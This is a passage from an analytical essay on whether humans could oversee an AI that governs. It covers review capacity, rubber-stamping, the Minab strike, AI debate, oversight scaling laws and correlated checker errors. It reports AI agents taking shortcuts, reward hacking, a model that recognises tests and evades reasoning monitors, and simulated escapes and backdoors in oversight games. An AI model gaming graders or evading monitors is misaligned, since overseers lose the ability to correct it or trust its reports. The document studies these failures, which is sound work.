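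The delay t is especially important in government. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, because the software that translates the code rejects it. An investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing, and a pension reform may take decades to go wrong. An experienced checker can often foresee a bad result without waiting for it, but experienced checkers are expensive. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice for three times the pay, each check costs 50% more.

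Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "runaway risk zone". They measure the danger by subtracting the share of tasks that people can afford to verify from the share that machines can do cheaply. If machines can do 70% cheaply and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 20 points, and between 20% and 50% of all tasks are in the zone, depending on how much the two groups overlap. They expect companies to use AI for such tasks anyway, because the companies keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. Ministers would face a similar temptation, because they would get the credit for shorter queues while other people suffered from the AI's mistakes.

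The model is theoretical, its cost curves are assumptions, and its conclusion depends partly on how it defines human verification. Once someone turns a check into a measurable test, such as an automatic test of a program, the test counts as machine work in the model, so human verification is whatever remains hard to measure. But a lot of governing is hard to measure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) do best in software, where errors show up quickly. They struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to assess the work, and in long-term planning, where there is no known best plan to compare theirs with. Governing is much more like law and planning than like software.

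### Four ways to stretch attention

No government has ever had time to check everything its officials do, so governments have found ways of using their attention well. The simplest is to look hardest where the most is at stake. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a classic rule in statistics, which makes the number of human checks on each kind of task proportional to

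√(importance × unreliability of the AI / cost of a check).

If one kind of decision is four times as important as another and otherwise similar, it gets twice as many checks. Nobody knows in advance where the AI will be unreliable, so the method learns this from the checks themselves. On a real survey of 68 questions, it was as accurate as spreading the checks evenly and used up to 4.5% fewer human answers. In scenarios constructed so that importance, cost and reliability all varied, it reduced errors by up to 40%. When the AI is about equally unreliable everywhere, adapting the checks to its reliability gains very little.

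These results are about estimating averages, which is easier than finding one disastrous decision. Reviewing decisions by their stakes also requires knowing which ones have high stakes. With a million decisions a day, the AI would probably do the sorting, and so would choose what its overseers saw. Some high-stakes decisions look trivial, such as leaving one line unchanged in a database of buildings.

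Random audits can deter theft even when they are rare, provided the penalties are heavy. If a dishonest contractor can steal €1,000 and has a 0.9% chance of being caught, the fine must be more than about €111,000 to make the theft unprofitable on average. In an experiment on village roads in Indonesia, published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

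It is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI. People could retrain or replace it, which might deter an AI that wanted to stay in office. An aligned AI would need no deterrent, and one that planned to seize power would only have to avoid punishment until it succeeded. Audits would be more likely to deter the people who maintain the AI and supply its data.

A third method is to wait for complaints. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. Legislators can conduct "police patrols", looking for wrongdoing themselves. They can also set up "fire alarms", giving citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency has done, object to it and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take up less of legislators' time and draw their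 attention to problems that voters care about. They were replying to the many observers who thought Congress neglected oversight.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, would suit an AI ruler quite well in one respect, because everyone who receives a decision knows something about their own case. But people can complain only about harm they notice. A woman who is refused a permit will know about it, but she may never hear of a grant she was entitled to. If a mistake costs ten million taxpayers €3 each, they lose €30 million in total, and perhaps nobody bothers to complain. If a mistake kills someone, a complaint can't undo the harm.

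Complaints also take time to read. If 1% of the million daily decisions led to a complaint, the 10,000 complaints would use up more than half of the 18,000 reviews. If AI made complaining almost effortless and the share rose to 3%, the reviewers couldn't even keep up with the complaints.

The last method is to add layers of supervisors, as Mill's despot would have to. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that the people at the top of a hierarchy lose some control at every level, and that this limits how large a firm can usefully grow. Suppose the state did hire the 28,000 reviewers it needs to check everything, with one supervisor for every ten people. It would need four levels of supervisors between the reviewers and the minister. If each of the five steps up preserved 90% of what the minister needed to know, the minister would receive only 59% of it.

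Layers of oversight work better when each one looks for something different. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where a radiologist corrects individual AI reports, a developer watches for a decline in quality across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining in response to reports from patients. The developer may notice a gradual decline that no radiologist could see. But nobody checks every scan a second time, so a rare error that the radiologist misses will probably go unnoticed.

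### What people do when they review AI

The calculations above assume that reviewers actually review, which researchers have doubted for decades. Naito cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and to step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, the jobs that suit them least.

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also thought the policies could do harm by making it look acceptable for a government to use a faulty algorithm as long as a person is nominally in charge. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and to submit their reasons to democratic review. Green wrote before AI agents could carry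 out long tasks alone, so his survey is now mainly of historical interest, but later evidence supports the same conclusion.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists give AI agents ordinary research tasks and then examine the results and the records of what the agents did. Some agents appeared to have finished a task, but a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The fieldwork covered only one laboratory, and its staff were experts whose job was to look for such failures. An official with a queue of cases would probably find fewer.

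Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. (A reviewer who can only approve or reject also lacks the range of responses that Ashby's law requires.) They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting it to fail. The reviewer may then be blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

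A better AI may make human review worse. The total number of harmful decisions might still fall if, for example, the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes and reviewers catch half as large a share of them. But the total also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision but a hundred times as many decisions, it will make ten times as many mistakes.

The best figures on how people review AI come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests or told the program to stop asking about a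 type of command.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also publishing the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people get used to clicking "yes". If the 500 reviewers in the earlier example spotted 13.6% of the harmful decisions they saw instead of half, the chance that all 500 harmful decisions went undetected would rise from about 1% to about 29%.

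More encouragingly, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. People seem to pay attention when they get a few meaningful choices instead of hundreds of small ones. For government, this suggests having people approve the AI's general policy on, say, housing permits and letting it decide individual applications. They would then rely on the AI to follow the policy, but they could check a sample of its decisions.

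Experience doesn't seem to make people more cautious. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. This could be complacency or justified trust in a tool they know well. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and the users themselves may not know.

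### Speed in the Iran war

The American military used AI at very high speed in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then recommends targets and weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

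A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have spent longer on each, because several teams can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. Systems like Maven save much more labour in finding targets than in checking them. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that in exercises 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If a proper check of one target took an hour, checking 1,000 would take 125 people working eight hours each.

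On the first day a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on early findings told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the military's record of the site had not been updated to reflect the change.

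AI's part in this is disputed. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that the people who had supplied Maven with old data were to blame. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports that a spokesman for US Central Command told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster" and that people still ordered the strikes. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor also thought the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

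These explanations are compatible. An old record can mislead a careful officer as easily as it can mislead a machine, and armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. But the school had a website and was active on social media, so someone with time to look beyond the military's file could have found it. A reviewer who only checked the target against the same outdated record would have approved it. Proper review therefore has to include independent evidence, which increases L while AI is increasing V.

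Maven's role was formally advisory. Humans made the final decision, but that did not guarantee they had time to make it well, which is a problem for people who want AI only to advise governments. It is less of a problem for peacetime policy, where a ministry can usually take another week. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A government could similarly confuse the number of permits it issued with success.

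### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers need to be good at the work they review, and most people get good at something by doing it. A junior tax inspector learns what fraud looks like by going through thousands of dull returns. If an AI handles those returns, the country saves the junior's salary but has no senior inspector twenty years later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Their formula for the cost of verification has experience (S) in the denominator, so this cost rises as experience declines.

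Experts also face what has been called the "codifier's curse". They have good reason to record what they know and sell it as training data, but the AI that learns from it then takes over their work. Each expert may gain from selling, even if the profession ends up with too few people who can judge the AI.

The loss would be slow and easy to miss. Suppose the 500 reviewers each work for 30 years, their ages are evenly spread, and the state stops training new ones. About 17 would retire each year. After five years, more than 400 would still be working. After 15 years, only half would be left, and replacing the others would take as long as training an expert.

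People who keep their jobs may lose skill too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that can become cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI that pointed out suspicious spots, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients in the two periods may explain part of the decline. But it is a warning about reviewers, since these doctors were still examining patients themselves and had used the AI for only a few months.

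Deliberate practice would help. Catalini and colleagues expect AI simulations to let people gain experience faster than they could on the job, much as pilots learn to handle engine failures in a simulator. A tax inspector could practise on thousands of invented returns with known frauds hidden in them. This would also give a reliable measure of how much reviewers catch, and the state could slip the same invented cases into their daily work to keep them alert. But this works only for failures that someone has thought to invent, and Bainbridge thought automation leaves people least prepared for unfamiliar ones.

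### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must make sure its overseers are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

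None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems a few days before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as policing, migration, justice, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems like Maven.

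Article 14 requires much of what Passi and Singh think oversight needs, including knowledge of the system and the power to stop it. It does less to ensure that people have enough time, since it sets no minimum length for a review and no minimum share of decisions that people must look at. The exception is that when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Being aware of one's own bias may not help much, since Naito notes that explanations from an AI have often failed to reduce people's excessive trust in it.

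A more specific law could require a ministry to publish its coverage, test its reviewers with planted errors, and stop handing decisions to an AI when reviewers catch too few of those errors. Such rules would be expensive and would slow the AI down. Without them, the government in the earlier example could train its 500 reviewers well and give each a stop button, and 98.2% of the AI's decisions would still take effect before anyone had looked at them.

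## Whether AI can check AI

If 500 reviewers can look at only 1.8% of an AI's decisions, other AIs could look at the rest. They could read a million decisions a day and, unlike human reviewers, would not retire. They might not need to be as able as the AI they check, since it is often easier to spot a mistake than to avoid making one. Researchers call it scalable oversight when a weaker overseer, often helped by AI, supervises a stronger AI. Some methods for doing this already work well on mathematics and programming, but they may not work as well on governing, which is a different kind of problem.

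### Where checking is easier than doing

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes a few seconds. Computer scientists put problems that a computer can solve quickly in a class called P, and problems whose answers it can check quickly in a class called NP. Here "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

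Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case of easy checking. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in a formal language, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a computer finished checking it in 2014. Proof checkers such as Lean work on the same principle. People have to trust only a small part of the program, which experts can read and which works the same way however clever the proof's author was. If a checker like this accepted a superintelligent AI's proof, people would have excellent reason to believe the theorem, even if no human could ever follow the proof.

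Someone still has to read the theorem, because a proof checker can't verify that it is the one people wanted. People can manage this for a statement about spheres, but nobody knows how to write "this tax reform is good for the country" in a form that a program could check.

Suppose an AI proposes halving the tax on company profits and predicts that investment will be 10% higher in eight years. Other AIs could check the arithmetic, look for contradictory clauses, and compare the forecast with what happened elsewhere. But the result won't be known until two elections later. If investment has risen by 7% by then, nobody will be able to observe how much it would have risen under the old tax, which might have been 2% or 9%. Even if the forecast was exactly right, a citizen who cares more about wages than investment may consider the reform a failure.

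A treaty is even harder to check. If no war follows, the treaty may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. A state that issues 10,000 building permits can compare similar cases and learn from them, but it signs a treaty like this only once. AI checkers would be most useful for the parts of a decision that resemble a proof, such as the sums in a budget, and least useful for judging whether the budget was wise.

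### Two AIs and a judge

The best-developed proposal for going further is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a weaker judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, one AI recommends a holiday in Bali. The other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, without knowing everything about Bali. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

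The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because a debate follows only one line of argument. Suppose Alice says there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. The judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

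A judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge, by watching a debate in which both sides play perfectly, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always finds the flaw in a lie. It also assumes that the judge applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and listed reasons for doubt. People may believe whatever they want to hear. Some judgments require adding up many pieces of weak evidence, and a single line of argument is poorly suited to that. Their method for checking a long simulation also fails if the simulation involves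 chance, since every step can look plausible while the overall outcome is very unlikely. This is a serious problem for public policy because nearly every forecast about a treaty or a pension system involves chance.

### Making honesty affordable

Unlimited computing power is a large assumption, because a lie may take little computation to tell and a lot to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest AI can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of it works.

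Debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking a question into smaller ones and examining only the part in dispute. But a dishonest debater may break an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent can't locate the flaw, even when both know there is one. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives only the probability that each part is true. The prover must then identify a part where the estimator is wrong and say whether the probability is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by confusing it. An honest estimator needs only about as much computation as its opponent.

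The method errs on the side of safety, so it rejects some true arguments that depend on very precise probabilities. Suppose the case for a treaty needs 20 separate claims to be true. If each claim is 99% likely, the whole case is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, the whole case is only 36% likely. Few people could tell 95% from 99% on a question of diplomacy, so it is reasonable to distrust such an argument, though it might still be correct. Three of the co-authors also found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of an early version of the work.

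The most striking recent result concerns the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge looks only there. For a calculation with s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

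bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits. If government worked like this, the shortage of reviewers' hours would almost disappear. But the result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and each step has to be as simple as a single operation in a computer's circuits. The judgment that a wilderness is worth more than 400 mining jobs does not break down into steps like that.

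### Real judges

Human judges can become more accurate after reading AI debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments about little-known technologies. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from slightly below the 50% expected from guessing to slightly above it. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI.

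Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical style that appeals to known human biases. This shifted judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the style swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the shift is half the size of the gain Carro and colleagues found, and a superintelligent debater would presumably be more persuasive than these models.

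People also have difficulty checking an AI that they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. In one study, 192 people answered hard questions after talking with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

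AI judges don't get bored, but debate doesn't always make them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

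Debate may be more useful during training. When developers train an AI with another AI as its grader, it often learns what the grader wrongly accepts, so its marks go up while its work gets worse. This is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge soon became unreliable on its own, but adding a critic kept it reliable for much longer and raised the trained model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

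This is good evidence that a weaker AI can usefully supervise a stronger one, at least in mathematics. In early trials, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited how many words it could use. They could see that something was wrong because they had the correct answers to compare with, which a government training an AI to write good treaties wouldn't have.

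### Overseeing a much stronger AI

Most of these experiments involve small differences in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the stronger player is rated d points higher, the weaker one should win with probability

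1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A gap of 100 points gives the weaker player a 36% chance of winning. The chance falls to about 9% at 400 points and about 1% at 800.

Engels and colleagues worked out how good each model was as a Guard and as a Houdini in every game. They compared this with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Skill at a particular game may rise faster or slower than general ability, so a general gap of 400 points doesn't always leave the Guard with a 9% chance. The researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed at that gap:

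- In Debate, a judge had to pick the debater who was defending the right answer. The estimate was 51.7%.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers had to identify the one player who was secretly eliminating them. The estimate was 13.5%.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard had to notice that a program contained a hidden function. The estimate was 10.0%.
- In Wargames, a monitor had to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The estimate was 9.4%.

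Debate's figure looks better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. A government would not accept any of these figures for a system that protects its tax records, let alone its army.

The figures are rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for 400 points extrapolate beyond the data. The games were simple, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to deceive. All the models are far weaker than current ones. Some of the trends were encouraging, because Guards gained more from extra general ability than Houdinis did in every game except Backdoor Code. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing a hidden function that worked, but no better at hiding it.

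### Chains of supervision

A weak overseer might do better by working in stages. People could check an AI slightly stronger than themselves, use it to check a stronger one, and so on up to the AI that governs. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and they already assume the best number of stages for each game in their four estimates.

The chain works only if every step works, so if the steps are independent, their probabilities of success multiply. Five steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99% of the time.

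Shorter steps are easier, but a chain needs more of them, so whether splitting the gap helps depends on the game. Take a general gap of 400 points and suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If neither role has a built-in advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, so the second step makes things worse. Now suppose that the rules favour the Guard by 400 points. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two 58%, and a chain of three 56%. A chain therefore helps only if checking is already easier than evading the check, and even then, adding too many steps lowers the chance of success.

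The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent. But one failure could make every later check unreliable, because an untrustworthy AI that passed its own check would be checking the next AI.

Governments would also have to repeat the exercise, since developers keep replacing their models. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half life", the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to 50%. If a country changed its ruling AI once a year, and each change carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the half-life would be about six and a half years. With a 1% risk it would be 69 years, which is shorter than many constitutions have lasted.

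### Checkers that make the same mistake

Additional checkers can also work side by side. As with several AIs that must agree on a plan, this helps less if they make the same mistakes, and even a partial overlap in their mistakes limits how much adding checkers can help.

Suppose an AI ruler's decisions contain 1,000 faults, and each checker misses 100 of them. If the checkers' mistakes were unrelated, two checkers would both miss about 10 faults, and five would almost certainly catch everything. But suppose all the checkers miss the same 50 faults because developers trained them on similar data, and only their other mistakes are unrelated. Two checkers would then both miss about 53 faults, and five or even a hundred would still miss 50.

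Real models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. So the most accurate models, which a government would most want to use as checkers, may also be the least independent of one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

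Panels of AI judges have done little better. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated votes from one small model, and accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. People's mistakes seem to overlap less. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while none of the AI panels brought a significant gain.

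Forecasting is closer to what governments do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. A cabinet that asked all three models about a new tax would learn only a little more than by asking one, but their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

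This weakens the proposal to have several companies' AIs agree on each decision, but the proposal still has some value. One company's AI might be secretly loyal to that company, but its rivals' AIs are unlikely to share that loyalty. The AIs are more likely to share errors on subjects they all learned from the same books, websites and human graders, such as political morality.

### What tests can show about a model's motives

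Checking an AI's decisions one by one would matter less if people could establish that the AI was aligned. Developers mostly look for evidence of alignment by putting models in test situations and watching what they do.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 10,000 tests. If the tests are a fair sample of the situations it will meet when governing, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about three times in 10,000. An AI that made a million decisions a day could still make almost 300 bad ones. We lose even this assurance if the model can tell tests from real work and behaves differently in the two.

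Models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the company also found that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings come from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). They don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra is misaligned, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But they make good test results less informative and weaken the hope, which Caputo had for the courts, that reading an AI's written reasoning would show its true reasons.

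Training raises the same problem, because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Some results are hopeful. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although this training was about other people's choices, the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

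But when the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved and its results on separate audits did not. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the training had worked. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, warned more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

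Governing a country would be very different from any test. No laboratory can let a model run a real treasury for ten years to see what it does when nobody can stop it. Companies have some evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings, but not nearly enough to show that an AI holding final power would meet Adelstein's first condition, alignment.

### Who checks the last checker

In the *Republic*, a speaker says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian. An AI ruler would need one, and if that guardian were also an AI, people would have to ask what checks it. Adding another AI would raise the same question, so at some point somebody has to trust a checker that nothing else checks.

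People sometimes have good reason to trust a checker without adding another to check it. They can trust the core of a proof checker because experts have read it and separate programs can check the same proof. They can trust an AI that detects tax fraud if investigators later find out whether its accusations were true in thousands of cases a year. Neither reason applies to an AI that judges whether a treaty is wise. Nobody could read such a system the way they can read a short program, and a country that signed five major treaties a year would need two centuries to build a record of a thousand.

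Human institutions also rest on trust in the end. The American judge Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was infallible only because its decisions were final. But citizens have reasons to trust a supreme court even without a higher court to check it. Its judges live under the laws they interpret and disagree with one another in public, and other lawyers can follow and criticize their reasoning.

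If an AI far more capable than any lawyer were the final checker, people would have to rely mainly on how its developers had trained it and how it had performed in tests. In practice they would be trusting a few hundred engineers, some of whom say that the training they give a model often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

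## When a veto helps, and whether power can be taken back

If people have to trust a final checker that nothing else checks, they may want to keep a veto. Adelstein thinks they would use it badly, because when people disagree with an AI that decides better than they do, we should expect the AI to be right in most cases. He argues that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play.

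He is probably right that most human objections would be mistaken. But a veto can still be worth having, because letting a bad decision through may do far more harm than blocking a good one.

### How often an objection is right

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and 1% of them are bad. Human reviewers object to 60% of the bad decisions and 10% of the sound ones. That gives 60 correct objections and 990 mistaken ones, so an objection is right only about 5.7% of the time. (This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Here an objection raises the chance that a decision is bad from 1% to 5.7%.)

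If every objection blocks a decision, the reviewers stop 16.5 sound decisions for each bad one. The veto therefore pays only if a bad decision costs more than 16.5 times as much as blocking a sound one. In general, if the AI errs with probability e, and reviewers object to a share h of bad decisions and a share f of sound ones, the cost ratio has to be higher than

(1 − e) × f / (e × h).

The figures are invented, since nobody has measured how well people spot a superintelligent AI's mistakes, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

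| Assumptions | Chance that an objection is right | A bad decision must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.7% | 16.5 times as much |
| The AI errs in only 0.1% of decisions | 0.6% | 166.5 times as much |
| Reviewers object to only 1% of sound decisions | 37.7% | 1.65 times as much |
| Two independent reviewers must both object | 26.7% | 2.75 times as much |

Reducing mistaken objections helps more than catching more bad decisions. Even if reviewers caught every bad decision, the original ratio would fall only to 9.9. Requiring two objections for a veto would lower it much further, but reviewers would then stop only 36% of the bad decisions.

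A veto works poorly in chess because blocking a good move can do about as much harm as allowing a bad one, and a beginner would miss most of Carlsen's few mistakes. Carlsen also has to play another move at once after a veto, whereas a parliament that blocks a new law can usually keep the old one and reconsider the proposal next month.

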